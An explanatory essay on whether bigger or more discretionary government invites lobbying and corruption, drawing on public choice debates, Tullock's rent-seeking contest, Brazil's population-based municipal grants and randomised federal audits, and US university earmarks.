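# Designing a government that well-funded interest groups cannot easily manipulate

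## The question and the basic model of lobbying

Lobbying is an attempt to change a government decision by giving officials arguments, information, campaign money or other help. Bribery has the same aim but uses an illegal payment. Economists study the two together because both usually aim at a rent, which is a gain that comes from a government decision and not from producing anything. For example, when a city caps the number of taxi licences, the owners of existing licences earn more for the same rides, and the extra income is a rent.

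An interest group is an organised body, such as a firm, an industry or a union, that spends resources to change a government decision in its favour. The group's stake is what the decision is worth to it, and therefore the most it would pay to get it. Political scientists call it capture when an official or agency ends up serving the group it should oversee. Anyone designing a government has to ask whether giving it more money or more freedom to decide will attract more lobbying and bribery, and which rules would protect it at low cost.

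Two bodies of theory help in designing the rules. Mechanism design is the study of mechanisms, which are sets of rules that turn what people report or do into a decision and payments, designed with people's self-interest in mind. A sealed-bid auction is a mechanism. Social choice theory is the study of social choice rules, such as majority voting, which turn many people's preferences or beliefs into one collective decision.

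### The dispute over limited government

Public choice economics treats politicians and officials as self-interested people who respond to incentives. James Buchanan, one of its founders, wrote in 1980 that rent seeking is "directly related to the scope and range of governmental activity". *Quotation of the day 3072* (DBx, 2020) quoted that sentence and concluded that a larger government brings larger waste. *Big Government Inevitably Invites Corruption* (Tupy, 2026) made the same case with current examples. A tariff waiver can be worth billions to one company and ruin its rival, so firms will pay to influence whoever grants it, and electing more honest people does not remove that incentive. Tupy, a fellow of the libertarian Cato Institute, would confine the state to courts, defence and a few public goods.

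In 2018 Cato Unbound, the Cato Institute's online forum, ran a debate on this view. It opened with Brink Lindsey and Steven Teles, who had written a book on how rules for finance, patents, professional licences and building push income towards the well-off. Their essay *Why the Character of Governance Matters* accepts the diagnosis of capture but rejects the small-government cure. It argues for limits on the character of governance, meaning how government acts on problems, rather than on its scope, meaning how many problems it takes on. For example, it compares two big-government programmes for retirement. Social Security, the US public pension, collects a payroll tax and sends out cheques, and voters can see both. Tax breaks for private retirement accounts serve the same purpose through rules that few Americans understand. Most of the benefit from these tax breaks goes to richer households,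 and the fund industry collects large fees.

Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, answered that nobody can keep government simple at its present scale. He argues that because one vote almost never decides an election, a sensible person spends little time studying policy, and groups with a stake take advantage of the inattention. A government that spends nearly 40% of national income and regulates most areas of life does more than voters can watch, and each added function leaves less public attention for the others. The argument assumes that public attention is scarce, which is hard to deny, and that cutting a function leaves behind nothing worth corrupting.

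The other participants disputed that second premise. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, predicted that under a weak state the rich would prey on others openly instead of capturing the government. Lindsey's reply, Cato Unbound's *Smaller Government Does Not Mean Less Rent-Seeking* (2018), pointed to the late nineteenth-century United States, where government was small and firms often found it cheaper to bribe judges and local officials than to obey the law. A firm that escapes a just law this way also collects a rent. Lindsey borrowed a hypothesis from the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer that as companies grew, the damages they owed for industrial accidents grew in proportion, while the cost of influencing a court rose more slowly, so corrupting the court became more profitable.

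Somin disputed both the logic and the history. In Cato Unbound's *Why Limited Government Is Harder to Capture*, he argued that a state with few functions need not be weak, since voters can monitor it more easily and would notice open predation. In a later essay he added that corruption fell during the period Lindsey had chosen, and that interest groups had designed or taken over many of its new regulations of railways and utilities. If so, firms judged agencies easier to capture than courts, the reverse of what Glaeser and Shleifer supposed. The disagreement comes down to how hard courts are to capture compared with agencies, which neither man had measured.

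### Three meanings of power

Countries whose governments spend a larger share of national income have, on balance, lower perceived corruption, according to the survey of research in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Larger Governments Have Less Corruption* (2016). This does not support the economist Gary Becker's claim, made in the headline "If you want to cut corruption, cut government", that bigger governments are more corrupt. But the result changes with the corruption index and control variables used. Several studies find no relation, and a few find a weak one in Becker's direction. Evidence from within countries is mixed. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *The “Big Government Causes Corruption” Zombie Shambles On*, researchers comparing 290 Swedish municipalities found less corruption in those that spent more, but research on US states found more corruption in those with larger public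 sectors. Causation could also run the other way, if people accept higher taxes where they already trust officials.

These figures settle so little partly because "more power" can mean three things. A government may have more to hand out, such as a larger budget or authority over a more valuable market. It may have more discretion, meaning that officials or the legislature can choose who gains and who loses instead of applying a fixed rule. Or it may be better able to refuse interest groups because it has more political capital, which is the resources it can spend to get its way against them, as distinct from the favours it can hand out.

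If the law divides a $100 million school-building fund by pupil numbers, doubling the fund gives no single school a reason to lobby the minister, although it gives all schools more reason to fight over the formula. If the minister picks the schools, doubling the fund doubles the value of the minister's favour. Even then, a minister with good data of her own and a safe majority can turn down a weak application that a more vulnerable colleague would approve.

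Government spending as a share of national income measures only hand-outs, and not all of them. Social Security takes up an enormous part of the budget but gives officials few favors to sell, while tariff waivers hardly appear in the budget and give them many. The high-spending countries of northern Europe probably also have strong administrations, so comparing spending totals may attribute to size an effect of strength. The participants in the debate often meant different things. Most of Tupy's examples concern discretion, while Farrell and Lindsey were worried about strength. Somin came close to separating the two when he allowed that a government that spent heavily on a few functions might be harder to capture than one that spent less and regulated widely.

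The three can also substitute for one another. Farrell cited a proposal by the political scientists Nolan McCarty, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal for financial regulators, who depend on banks for the information they need to supervise them. The political scientists argued that because these regulators are too weak to judge each case well, legislators should limit their discretion by writing blunt rules, such as a ban on the most dangerous products or a cap on the size of banks.

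### Who organises

Somebody has to pay for lobbying, however large the rent it could win. A tariff benefits every producer in the industry, including those who paid nothing to win it, so each has a reason to let the others pay. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) therefore concludes that members of a large group will not fund lobbying, even when they all agree on the goal, unless they are forced to or get a private reward for it. Small groups can lobby without either, because one member's share of the gain may exceed the whole cost. *Collective action* (Olson, 2008) shows how this share shrinks with group size. In a group of ten equal members, each gets a tenth of what its own effort achieves for the group, and in a group of a million each gets a millionth.

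Suppose a $1 million campaign would secure a tariff that brings an industry $100 million a year and costs 50 million households $120 million, or $2.40 each. If the industry consists of two equal firms, each would gain $50 million, and either would pay for the campaign alone. If it consists of a million small growers, each would gain $100. A grower who gave the full $100 would fund one ten-thousandth of the campaign and, if the gift affected the outcome in proportion, would get back one cent. A household with $2.40 at stake has no reason even to read about the tariff. With two firms the tariff passes, although it costs households $20 million a year more than it brings the industry.

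Olson's evidence was mostly counts of organisations. In a congressional index of lobbies from the late 1940s, 825 of 1,247 represented business. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. The large groups that lasted had a private benefit they could offer to members or withhold from non-members. American doctors got journals and help with malpractice suits from their association, and many unions made membership a condition of the job.

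He did not think business always wins. Single industries obtained tariffs and tax loopholes, but business as a whole is a large group, and it failed to stop progressive taxation and social-welfare laws. How a government divides up its decisions should therefore affect which groups try to influence them. A separate vote on each industry's tariff attracts a few firms at a time, while a single vote on the general level of tariffs attracts groups with opposing interests.

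### Tullock's contest

Olson's argument is about who takes part. In 1980 Gordon Tullock, who had started the economic study of rent seeking in 1967, published a model of how much participants spend. The model is a contest in which rivals spend money to win a prize, and spending more raises a rival's chance of winning. *Where are the Rent Seekers?* (Hillman and Ursprung, 2016) sets out the standard version.

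There are *n* rivals, and each values the prize at *V*. A rival's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent, as if every dollar bought one lottery ticket. If the others together spend *S*, a rival that spends *x* expects to gain

V · x/(x + S) − x.

One more dollar raises the chance of winning by S/(x + S)², so the rival keeps adding money until V · S/(x + S)² = 1. The rivals are identical, so in equilibrium, where none can do better by changing its own spending, they all choose the same *x*. Then S = (n − 1)x and x + S = nx. Putting these into the condition gives each rival's spending and the total:

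x = (n − 1)V/n²

nx = (n − 1)V/n.

With a prize of 100, two rivals spend 25 each, or 50 in all. Neither would gain by changing its spending. Raising it to 35, for example, would lift a rival's chance of winning from 50% to about 58%, which is worth about 8 but costs 10. Ten rivals spend 9 each, or 90 in all, and each gains only 1 on average. Doubling the prize to 200 doubles total spending, to 100 with two rivals and 180 with ten. Tullock regarded this money as a loss to society, since the prize only moves wealth from some people to others, while the lobbyists could have been producing something.

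The model supports the advocates of limited government on hand-outs, because a larger prize in an open contest draws proportionally more spending. A fixed rule that leaves no discretion ends the contest over individual awards, because no applicant's spending can change them. Now suppose a strong government turns everyone away with probability *q*, whatever they spend. The rivals then compete for an expected prize of (1 − q)V, and their total spending falls to (1 − q)(n − 1)V/n. Two rivals spend a total of 50 to win 200 from a government that refuses half the time, the same as they spend to win 100 from one that never refuses.

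Olson's large and small groups fit into the same framework. Hillman and Ursprung consider two groups whose members each decide alone how much to give. If winning is worth v₁ to each member of one group and v₂ to each member of the other, total spending is v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂), however many members there are. If winning is worth $50 million to each of the two firms and $2.40 to each household, total spending is about $2.40 and the industry is almost certain to win. Real lobbies spend more than that, but for them too the price of influence, meaning what an interest group must spend to change a decision, depends on how hard the other side fights and can be far below what is at stake. Tullock himself was puzzled that lobbies spend so little compared with what they gain.

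Becker was more hopeful, arguing that competition between groups should leave only the forms of redistribution that waste little. Taxes and subsidies waste some money, so taxpayers lose more than a dollar for every dollar the recipients gain, and should therefore fight harder. As Hillman and Ursprung report, Toke Aidt showed in 2003 that this holds only if every group is organised and active. The 50 million households in the tariff example are neither. Olson's claim that larger groups fight less does not follow from contest theory alone. If members find each further dollar harder to give than the last, a larger group may spend more in total, so the claim has to rest on evidence.

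### What the contest leaves out

The government in Tullock's model is passive. A lottery picks the winner, and each rival's chance depends on how much the rivals spend. In *Contestable Policies*, Epstein and Nitzan add a politician who proposes the policy, foresees the lobbying it will provoke, and cares about both public welfare and the money lobbyists spend. Because higher stakes bring in more lobbying, such a politician may propose something more extreme than the favoured group itself wants, such as a minimum wage above the one the union would have chosen. Discretion is then valuable to the politician, who has a reason to create prizes as well as award them.

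The basic model also fixes the prize in advance. In most real disputes, groups fight over its size, and the people who would pay for it oppose them. Epstein and Nitzan find that interest groups that write their own proposals tend to moderate them, since a milder proposal provokes less opposition and saves both sides money.

The basic model assumes open competition between rivals with equal stakes, but unequal stakes can change the result a good deal. In the extreme version of the contest, where the highest spender always wins and no one recovers what they spent, only the two contenders with the highest stakes take part, and their total spending does not on average exceed the lower of those two stakes. So a dominant firm can win a very large prize cheaply if nobody else has much to gain from stopping it.

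Tullock's rivals also cannot make deals. Two rivals competing for 100 would both be better off if they agreed to spend 1 each instead of 25, since their odds would stay even and they would save 48 between them. The agreement would not hold without enforcement, because if one spends 1, the other does best by spending 9 and winning nine times in ten. Officials can also make deals by settling terms with one group before any contest begins. An industry with such a deal may spend very little on lobbying afterwards, so its low spending would be poor evidence that it lacks influence.

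## Brazil's municipal transfers: more money, more corruption, and random audits

Comparisons between whole countries or states cannot show whether money itself corrupts, because rich and poor governments differ in too many other ways. Corrupt politicians may be better at obtaining funds, and poor regions may both elect weak politicians and receive more aid. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2012) avoided this problem by studying Brazil, where the size of a town's federal grant depends on which side of a population threshold the town falls.

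Their evidence concerns theft and favouritism by mayors, and their model has no interest groups, so the study bears only indirectly on lobbying by outsiders. It does test whether office-holders abuse their office more when they have more money to hand out and the same discretion over it, which is one part of the dispute over limited government.

### A grant that jumps with population

Brazilian mayors run schools, clinics and local public works, mostly with money from higher levels of government. In towns of fewer than 50,000 people, local taxes bring in 6% of revenue. The Fundo de Participação dos Municípios (FPM), a constitutional fund that passes on a fixed share of two federal taxes, is the largest source and provides 40%. Mayors must spend 15% of this money on education and 15% on health, and can spend the rest as they like.

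Each state gets a fixed share of the fund, and each town in the state gets a coefficient λ that depends on its population. Town *i* then receives

FPMᵢ = (the state's share) · λᵢ / (the sum of λ over all towns in the state).

The coefficient is 0.6 for a town with up to 10,188 inhabitants and 0.8 for one with 10,189 to 13,584. It rises by 0.2 at each further threshold and reaches 2.0 at 44,149. A town of 10,189 people is therefore entitled to a third more money than a town of 10,188 in the same state. Towns just below and just above a threshold are otherwise much alike, so any sharp difference in corruption between them is probably an effect of the money. Brollo and colleagues applied this comparison, called a regression discontinuity design, to the first seven thresholds, which cover about 90% of Brazilian municipalities.

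Many towns did not receive the amount that their population implied. When some municipalities split in the 1990s, lawmakers froze the coefficients of those that had lost people, and the transition to the correct figures lasted until 2008. The federal audit court, which sets the coefficients, also used population figures that sometimes differed from the national statistics office's estimates, and tampering is one possible reason. If well-connected mayors could get their towns counted as above a population cutoff, there would be more such mayors above it, and comparing towns on either side would mix the effect of money with the effect of connections.

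To avoid this, Brollo and colleagues used the statistics office's estimates to calculate what each town should have received. On average, an extra real of entitlement brought a town about 63 centavos. Dividing the effect of entitlement on corruption by 0.63 gives the effect of each real received, without using the part of the money that may have come through connections. The method fails if mayors could influence the estimates too, but the economists found no surplus of towns just above the thresholds. Towns on either side had also been similar in employment, household goods and access to water and sewers in 1980, before the present thresholds existed.

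The FPM formula leaves federal officials no discretion over how much each town gets, so a mayor has little reason to lobby them for a larger share. But the grant rises in steps with population, which gives mayors a reason to contest or falsify the count. In the towns studied, the average entitlement was about R$1.9 million in the bracket below the first threshold and R$2.5 million in the bracket above it, at 2000 prices. One more official inhabitant could therefore bring a town about R$600,000 a year. If the grant rose smoothly with population, one inhabitant would be worth about R$200, and hardly anyone would bother to falsify the count.

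### Why theft is harder to notice in a larger budget

The economists explain the effect of money with a career-concerns model, in which an office-holder behaves well in order to look able to the people who will decide his future. There are two terms of office with an election between them. In each term the mayor has a budget τ, takes an amount *r* for himself and spends the rest on public services *g*:

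g = θ(τ − r).

Here θ is the mayor's competence, so a mayor with a higher θ provides more services with the same money. Voters know the budget and see the services, but they don't see *r* or θ, and poor services could be due to theft or incompetence. They expect the mayor to steal some amount r*, so they estimate his competence as g/(τ − r*) and re-elect him if this is at least as high as the competence they expect from the challenger.

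Suppose the budget is 10 million, voters expect the mayor to steal 1 million, and his true competence is 1. If he steals 1 million, services are worth 9 million and voters estimate his competence correctly. If he steals 2 million, services are worth 8 million and voters estimate his competence at 8/9, which is 11% too low. If the budget is 20 million and voters still expect him to steal 1 million, stealing the extra million lowers services from 19 million to 18 million and the estimate by only 5%, so he loses fewer votes for the same theft.

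A mayor who weighs theft against re-election will steal until the last real he takes is worth exactly what it costs him in chances of a second term. Let α be the value to him of a stolen real after allowing for the risk of getting caught, V the value of a second term, and *s* the competence that voters expect from the challenger. Let ξ be the amount by which his chance of re-election falls for each unit by which voters raise the competence they demand of him. The mayor stops stealing when

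α = ξsV/(τ − r), and so τ − r = ξsV/α.

The left-hand side of the second equation is the money the mayor leaves for services. V grows with the budget, because a larger budget also leaves more to steal in the second term, and this gives him a reason not to steal the whole increase now. Theft and services therefore both increase. If V were fixed, the money for services would be fixed too, and he would steal all of any increase in the budget. A stronger challenger raises *s*, so the mayor has to leave more money for services.

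Brollo and colleagues added the decision to enter politics to this older model. They mainly assume that a more able person loses more if he is caught, because he has a better career outside politics, so a stolen real is worth less to him. Suppose that a stolen real is worth 0.5 to an able candidate and 0.8 to a weak one, that a mayor in his last term can steal a tenth of the budget, and that the prestige of office is worth 1 million to anyone. When the budget doubles from 10 million to 20 million, the value of office rises from 1.5 million to 2 million for the able candidate, a gain of 33%, and from 1.8 million to 2.6 million for the weak one, a gain of 44%. More weak candidates therefore enter. Voters in the model care only about how competent the next mayor will be, so when the challengers get worse, they demand less of the incumbent, who steals more and still wins more often.

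The prediction about candidates assumes that getting caught hurts able politicians more than weak ones, and it would reverse if the opposite were true. The Brazilian data give this assumption some support. Auditors found severe corruption under 41% of mayors with a university degree and 49% of those without one. This is only a correlation, since towns do not choose educated mayors at random.

### What the auditors found above the thresholds

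Brollo and colleagues measured corruption using federal auditors' reports on 1,202 municipal administrations from the 2001–04 and 2005–08 terms. The auditors visited towns chosen by lottery. The broad measure of corruption includes irregularities that could simply be bad administration, such as spending without receipts. The severe measure covers fraud, favouritism, inflated invoices and rigged procurement. To study political outcomes, the researchers used 2,877 mayoral elections from 2004 and 2008 in which the incumbent ran again, and measured challengers' quality by their education.

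| Outcome | Average | Effect of 10% more FPM money |
|---|---|---|
| Administrations with any irregularity (broad corruption) | 79% | +4.7 points |
| Administrations with severe corruption | 46% | +7.3 points |
| Audited money involved in severe violations | 2.1% | +0.9 points |
| Challengers with a university degree | 44% | −2.7 points |
| Incumbents re-elected | 59% | +4 points |

All five results go in the direction the model predicts, but their size is less certain. A VoxEU column by the same economists, based on an early draft, put the effects at 12 points for broad corruption and 10.1 for severe corruption. Corruption also does not rise steadily from the smallest towns to the largest, although average transfers triple. This is consistent with the results because population grows faster than the grant, so larger towns receive less per person. This pattern means that the effect appears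 only after a statistical adjustment for population and cannot safely be extrapolated to a doubling of the budget.

A larger grant could raise recorded corruption for reasons unrelated to voters, for example if auditors looked harder at richer towns. The economists answer that audit quality does not depend on budget size, because towns with larger budgets get more auditors or more of their time. Corruption also rose when they measured it as a share of the audited money. They then tested the model's central claim, that voters punish theft less when the budget is larger, with a method Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used in 2008. A lottery decides when auditors visit a town, so some voters learn about their mayor's corruption before the election and others only afterwards. The difference in re-election rates between the two groups of towns measures the punishment.

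Among 816 mayors eligible to stand again, disclosure before the election lowered the chance of re-election by about 20 points if the share of audited money involved in severe violations was one standard deviation (1.8 percentage points) higher. Brollo and colleagues estimate that this electoral punishment was 17% to 40% weaker where entitlement to transfers was one standard deviation higher, depending on the measure of severe corruption. They found no clear weakening with the broad measures of corruption. Much of the difference came from exposed mayors who did not stand again, perhaps because they or their parties expected to lose. The test supports the model's mechanism, though the weakening may be too small to explain all of the increase in corruption.

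The evidence for the claim about candidates is weaker. Transfers had no clear effect on the education of the mayors who won, and controlling for the challengers' education barely changed the effect of transfers on corruption. Transfers therefore seem to increase corruption mostly by leading the same kind of mayor to steal more.

The evidence on outsiders is mixed. The severe category includes contracts steered to a favoured firm, so some businesses must have shared in the gains. If larger budgets set off a contest like Tullock's, firms should also have given more to the campaigns of mayors above the thresholds, but the economists found no jump in campaign funds, including donations from firms. Those records don't include bribes and kickbacks, so the finding is evidence only against an increase in open, legal spending.

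### Schools, and money raised at home

Larger transfers can increase corruption and still improve public services. Stephan Litschig, who studied the same thresholds with data from the 1980s, found that towns with larger transfers spent more on public schools and had higher literacy rates. Brollo and colleagues accept this result, and their figures suggest how both effects can occur. The FPM is about 40% of revenue, so a 10% increase in it adds 4 reais to a budget of 100. If severe violations involved the same share of the whole budget as of the audited funds, the money involved would rise from 2.1 reais to about 3.1. By this rough calculation, about a quarter of the extra money would be involved in severe violations, leaving most of it for other uses.

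*Tax Me, but Spend Wisely?* (Gadenne 2017) compared transfers with local taxes, using a programme that helped Brazilian municipalities improve their tax collection and that towns joined at different times. Towns that joined collected more tax and used it to improve the quantity and quality of their school buildings and equipment. Extra grants, which mayors were equally free to spend, had no effect on any measure of local infrastructure. Gadenne's 2012 draft also reported that extra transfers led to more corruption, while extra taxes did not. She and Litschig disagree about whether grants help schools, perhaps because they studied different decades and different outcomes, buildings in her case and literacy in Litschig's.

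The contrast with taxes is hard to explain by the size of the budget alone, since a real buys the same whether it comes from a local taxpayer or from the federal government. In an early draft, Gadenne argued that citizens know more about the taxes they pay than about transfers. A voter who underestimates the budget cannot tell that services ought to be better. This fits Lindsey and Teles's point that voters can see both the costs and the benefits of Social Security. Swedish municipalities raise most of their money through a local income tax, which may also help explain why those that spend more are less corrupt. Gadenne (2019) concluded that donors would get more public investment by helping poorer governments to collect taxes than by giving them grants.

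### A lottery for auditors

In 2003 Brazil's government created a federal comptroller's office, the Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), which began to choose towns for audit by public lottery. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) describes the process. Officials held the draw in Brasília together with the national lottery. Towns of up to 500,000 inhabitants were eligible, and officials soon settled on drawing 60 at a time. They then randomly picked which federally funded projects to check in each town, such as building a school or buying medicines. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent one or two weeks examining the accounts and visiting the works. In Urbano Santos, in the north-eastern state of Maranhão, they found that the town had received money for school lunches but one school had gone a year without them. CGU published the reports online and sent them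 to prosecutors, the federal police, the courts and the town council.

Because the draw was public and random, no mayor could pay to be left out. Auditors could not choose which projects to inspect, so they could not bargain over the choice. Reformers in the Indian state of Gujarat randomly assigned pollution auditors for a similar purpose. A mayor could still try to bribe the visiting team, but the auditors had won their posts in a competitive examination, earned high salaries and worked in groups. Ferraz and Finan found no evidence that the auditors manipulated reports.

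Auditors can detect corruption only in the towns they visit, so the three economists compared towns that CGU was auditing again with towns it was auditing for the first time, within the same lottery and state. Chance had decided which towns had an earlier audit, so the difference between the groups shows the effect of that audit. In 983 audits from 2006 onwards, auditors found about 8% fewer corrupt acts in the previously audited towns, but no clear difference in mismanagement, such as badly completed paperwork. Mayors did not seem to be hiding corruption better, since neither the type of corruption nor the way towns divided their budgets changed.

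Past audits may have deterred corruption by raising mayors' estimates of the risk of another audit. Mayors could learn from experience because they did not know the exact risk, as CGU held as many as seven lotteries in some years and only one in others. Avis and colleagues assume that mayors start with a belief about the risk, give it the weight of 20 observations, and then revise it. A mayor who initially expected a 10% risk per term would raise this to about 14% after one audit and lower it to 9.5% after a term without one. One objection is that CGU exempted a town from the next several draws after an audit, so the true risk fell for a while. Mayors may instead have learned how serious the consequences of an audit were, and Avis and colleagues accept this as another reading of their results.

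The effect on neighbouring towns suggests some kind of learning, because the economists found it only in towns with local media. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5% in towns with an AM radio station and by 10.4% in towns with local television. The economists quote a political blog's story that the mayor of São Bento left town in a small plane when the radio announced that the mayor of nearby Satubinha had been arrested after an audit.

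Voters were probably not the main reason for the decline. An audit increased the chance of a later police operation or conviction by about 20%, and the increase was concentrated in towns that were the seat of a judicial district. Second-term mayors, who could not run again, reduced corruption about as much as first-term mayors. Avis and colleagues used a model of mayors and voters to attribute 72% of the reduction to fear of legal punishment, 28% to fear of losing votes and less than 1% to voters choosing better mayors. The split depends heavily on the model, since an earlier draft attributed 94% to costs other than lost votes. The version published in 2018 still attributes most of the effect to those costs.

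Fear of the law is an odd explanation because Brazilian courts are slow. *Internal transparency*, a study of budget rules in Brazilian municipalities, found that few officials who broke those rules were punished, and on average only after ten years of legal proceedings. Police raids and arrests come much sooner than final judgments, and mayors may fear them more. Even so, fear of the law would probably weaken if mayors learned that most cases end without punishment.

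The study doesn't measure any deterrence from the lottery itself, because every town in the comparison faced it. A separate experiment tested the threat of an audit in May 2009, when CGU told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised each one's chance of being audited by about 20 percentage points. Yves Zamboni and Litschig found that the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

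### What an audit costs, and what became of the lottery

The main cost of an audit is staff time, between 10 and 30 auditor-weeks in the field. Avis and colleagues assume that officials diverted 30% of the R$15 million in federal transfers that an average town received each year. By their estimate, an 8% reduction in that amount saves about R$355,000 a year for each audited town, or R$567,000 including the effect on neighbouring towns. At the lower figure, an audit of 30 auditor-weeks pays for itself within a year if each week costs less than about R$11,800, including travel and office work.

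The 30% figure is the weakest part of this calculation. Brollo and colleagues, who used earlier audits and coded irregularities differently, found irregularities of any kind in only about 5% of the audited money. At that rate the saving is about R$63,000 a year, and the break-even cost falls to R$2,100 per auditor-week. The calculation also assumes that stolen money falls in proportion to the number of corrupt acts. But Avis and colleagues found no sign that the effect fades in later terms, so the savings should continue for several years. The audits look cheap if the 30% figure is right, and probably still worthwhile if the 5% figure is.

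By February 2015 CGU had held 40 lotteries and audited 1,949 of Brazil's municipalities, some several times. Later that year CGU (2015) reorganised the programme into cycles and allowed its officials to choose towns either by public draw or by a "vulnerability matrix". According to *Ribeirão das Neves entra em programa de fiscalização de repasses*, a local news report, the matrix has 12 indicators, including economic development and the size of past transfers, and the draw would cover 45 towns per cycle. Officials still used a lottery for the third cycle in 2016. *Políticas educacionais e o Programa de Fiscalização em Entes Federativos* (Pimenta, 2021) covers audits from a fifth cycle that ran from 2016 to 2018. Under CGU's (2023) planning guidance, staff rank possible audits by risk. In 2025 CGU carried out audits in 374 municipalities and published 637 reports, but it is not clear whether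 it still chooses any towns by lottery.

Choosing by risk sends auditors where they are more likely to find something, but mayors with low scores know they have little to fear, and whoever designs the indicators gets some discretion over whom to audit. Combining risk-based selection with the lottery would keep every mayor at some risk and let researchers go on measuring whether audits work. The sums at stake have grown. Conexão Itajubá's *Valor do FPM acumulado em 2025 chegou a R$ 196 bilhões* reported that the FPM alone paid out more than R$196 billion in 2025, 14.6% more than the year before. Auditors examined about R$22 billion of federal money in total during the lottery's first 12 years.

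## The US Congress and local projects: earmarks and base closures

Brazil's federal government divides its main municipal grant by formula, so mayors have little reason to lobby officials for a larger share. The US Congress, by contrast, has often used earmarks, which are provisions that direct money to a named recipient, such as $10 million to Utah State University for a space laboratory. Without an earmark, a federal agency would usually award the money by competition or formula. Legislators have wide discretion over earmarks, but earmarks accounted for less than 1% of the federal budget in 2010, according to CMC Policy Lab's *Congressional Earmarking Reform*. They therefore help to show whether discretion attracts lobbying even when the budget stays the same size.

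Closing military bases poses the opposite problem, because legislators have to choose whose local project to end. Congress could not make this choice itself, so from 1988 it had a commission choose the bases, and Congress could only accept or reject the commission's list as a whole.

### What lobbying earned universities

In the late 1970s the president of Tufts University hired two lobbyists to get federal money for a nutrition centre. The lobbyists turned this work into a business, and others copied them. Academic earmarks grew from under $17 million in 1980 to nearly $1.7 billion in 2001, about a tenth of federal funding for university research. Most of the rest went through peer review, in which scientists judge competing proposals. Defenders of earmarks said that peer review favoured a few elite universities, whose own scientists sat on the review boards.

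The Association of American Universities called for a moratorium on earmarks in 1983, but nobody enforced it. Its president later told the Christian Science Monitor (*More colleges fish for funds*) that once some institutions were getting earmarks, the others had an incentive to seek them too. University spending on lobbying rose from $23 million in 1998 to $62 million in 2003, according to Chronicle of Higher Education figures cited in Marginal Revolution's *Academic rent-seeking and direct appropriations* (2005).

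Universities are unusually good subjects for a study of lobbying. A 1995 law makes them report their lobbying spending, and every earmark has a dollar value. As non-profits, they cannot fund political campaigns, so lobbying is almost their only way to influence Congress. The economists John de Figueiredo and Brian Silverman (2006) used these records to estimate the return on lobbying in *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*. Their 2002 working paper of the same title describes the data, which cover 2,382 institutions from 1997 to 1999. Those that lobbied spent about $126,000 a year on average and received $1.9 million in earmarks, 15 times as much.

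That ratio could be misleading, because a university that already expects an earmark has more reason to hire a lobbyist. The economists needed an instrument, something that affects a university's earmarks only by changing how much it lobbies. They chose the overhead rate, the percentage that a university adds to research grants to pay for buildings and administration. Each university negotiates its rate with the government, and rates ranged from 8% to 85%. A high rate makes an earmark more valuable to the university and leaves it more money for lobbyists, while legislators probably don't know the rate. The economists predicted each university's lobbying from its overhead rate, then checked whether universities with higher predicted lobbying received larger earmarks.

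The instrument has weaknesses. Universities with expensive laboratories may have high overhead rates and also be better at attracting earmarks, although the economists adjusted for medical schools, doctoral programmes and department quality. Their main estimates also used the previous year's lobbying as an instrument, which is valid only if lobbying has no lasting effect. Congressional staff told them that requests start afresh each year, but a leading lobbying firm said in its marketing material that winning an earmark takes one to two years.

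In the published estimates, the return on lobbying depends on whether the university's representative or senator sits on an appropriations committee, one of the two committees that write the annual spending bills. For a university with a representative on the House committee, 10% more lobbying brought 2.8% more earmark money, and for one with a senator on the Senate committee it brought 3.5% more. Universities with neither gained little or nothing. At the average figures for lobbying universities, a university with a committee member would get $54,000 to $67,000 from an extra $12,600 of lobbying, or roughly $4 to $5 per extra dollar. *Rent seeking in academia* (2005) quotes a New York Times column in which the economist Alan Krueger gave similar figures from the article before it was published. An extra dollar was associated with more than $4.50 for universities with a committee member and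 $1.56 for the others.

The 2002 working paper has much larger numbers. Universities that lobbied received $11 to $17 per dollar spent if they had a senator on the committee and $20 to $36 if they had a House member on it. These are average returns, meaning the total gains from lobbying divided by total spending on it. The estimated return on the last dollar spent was only $1.00 for universities with a senator on the committee and $1.29 for those with a House member. By those estimates, the universities that lobbied were spending about the right amount, whereas the later figures suggest that they could have gained by spending more. The last-dollar estimate depends heavily on how quickly returns are assumed to diminish, so the contrast between universities with and without a committee member is more reliable than any single rate of return.

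Earmarks to a state's universities tended to rise when the state gained a committee member and fall when it lost one. When Senator Lauch Faircloth, a member of the Senate committee, lost his seat in 1998, earmarks to North Carolina's universities fell by half the next year, even though the universities lobbied much more. Arizona gained a committee member in 1999, and its average university received 41% more with no increase in lobbying. In Arkansas, however, earmarks rose after the state's senator left the committee.

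In Tullock's contest each dollar buys the same chance of winning, whoever spends it, but here lobbying money helped only universities whose own legislator had discretion over the funds. Lobbyists probably helped by telling legislators who already wanted to help their districts about projects to fund. Because the cost was spread over all taxpayers, hardly anyone had a reason to oppose a particular earmark, and the price of influence stayed low. Yet about 95% of universities with a committee member did not lobby at all, some perhaps because they thought it improper.

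The Institute for the Study of Free Enterprise's *The Returns to Lobbying* estimates that local governments that lobbied earned a similar return, receiving $5 in earmarks for each extra dollar they spent on lobbying. The study uses falling house prices as an instrument for lobbying, because towns that expected to lose property-tax revenue lobbied more. Legislators may also have sent more money to hard-hit places without being lobbied, which would make the estimate too high. Between 2001 and 2014, local governments lobbied in only 19% of county areas, possibly because lobbying has high upfront costs.

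### The ban on earmarks and their return

In *Six Budget Reforms to Restrain Lobbyists and Special Interests*, Brian Riedl (2006) blamed lobbying on "a massive federal government" and proposed capping its growth. He also wanted Congress to ban earmarks, which then numbered about 14,000 a year, because applicants often had to hire a lobbyist and donate to a campaign to get one. Congress adopted the ban but not the cap. In 2007, after several scandals, two of which sent House members to prison, Congress began requiring legislators to request earmarks in writing, and in 2011 Republicans in both chambers imposed a moratorium. This removed one kind of discretion, but the government remained about as large as before.

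Lobbyists who specialised in earmarks lost business within months of the ban on them, according to Roll Call's *Earmark Ban Changes Spring Season for Lobbying Firms* (2011). Roll Call's *Earmark Ban Hits Lobbyists' Influence on Spending Bills* (2013) described serious losses at the firms that had pioneered earmark lobbying. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Eschewing Lobbyists, States Advocate for Themselves* (2014) reported that spending on lobbying by public officials and bodies fell from $94.6 million in 2010 to $71.5 million in 2013, a steeper decline than in lobbying overall.

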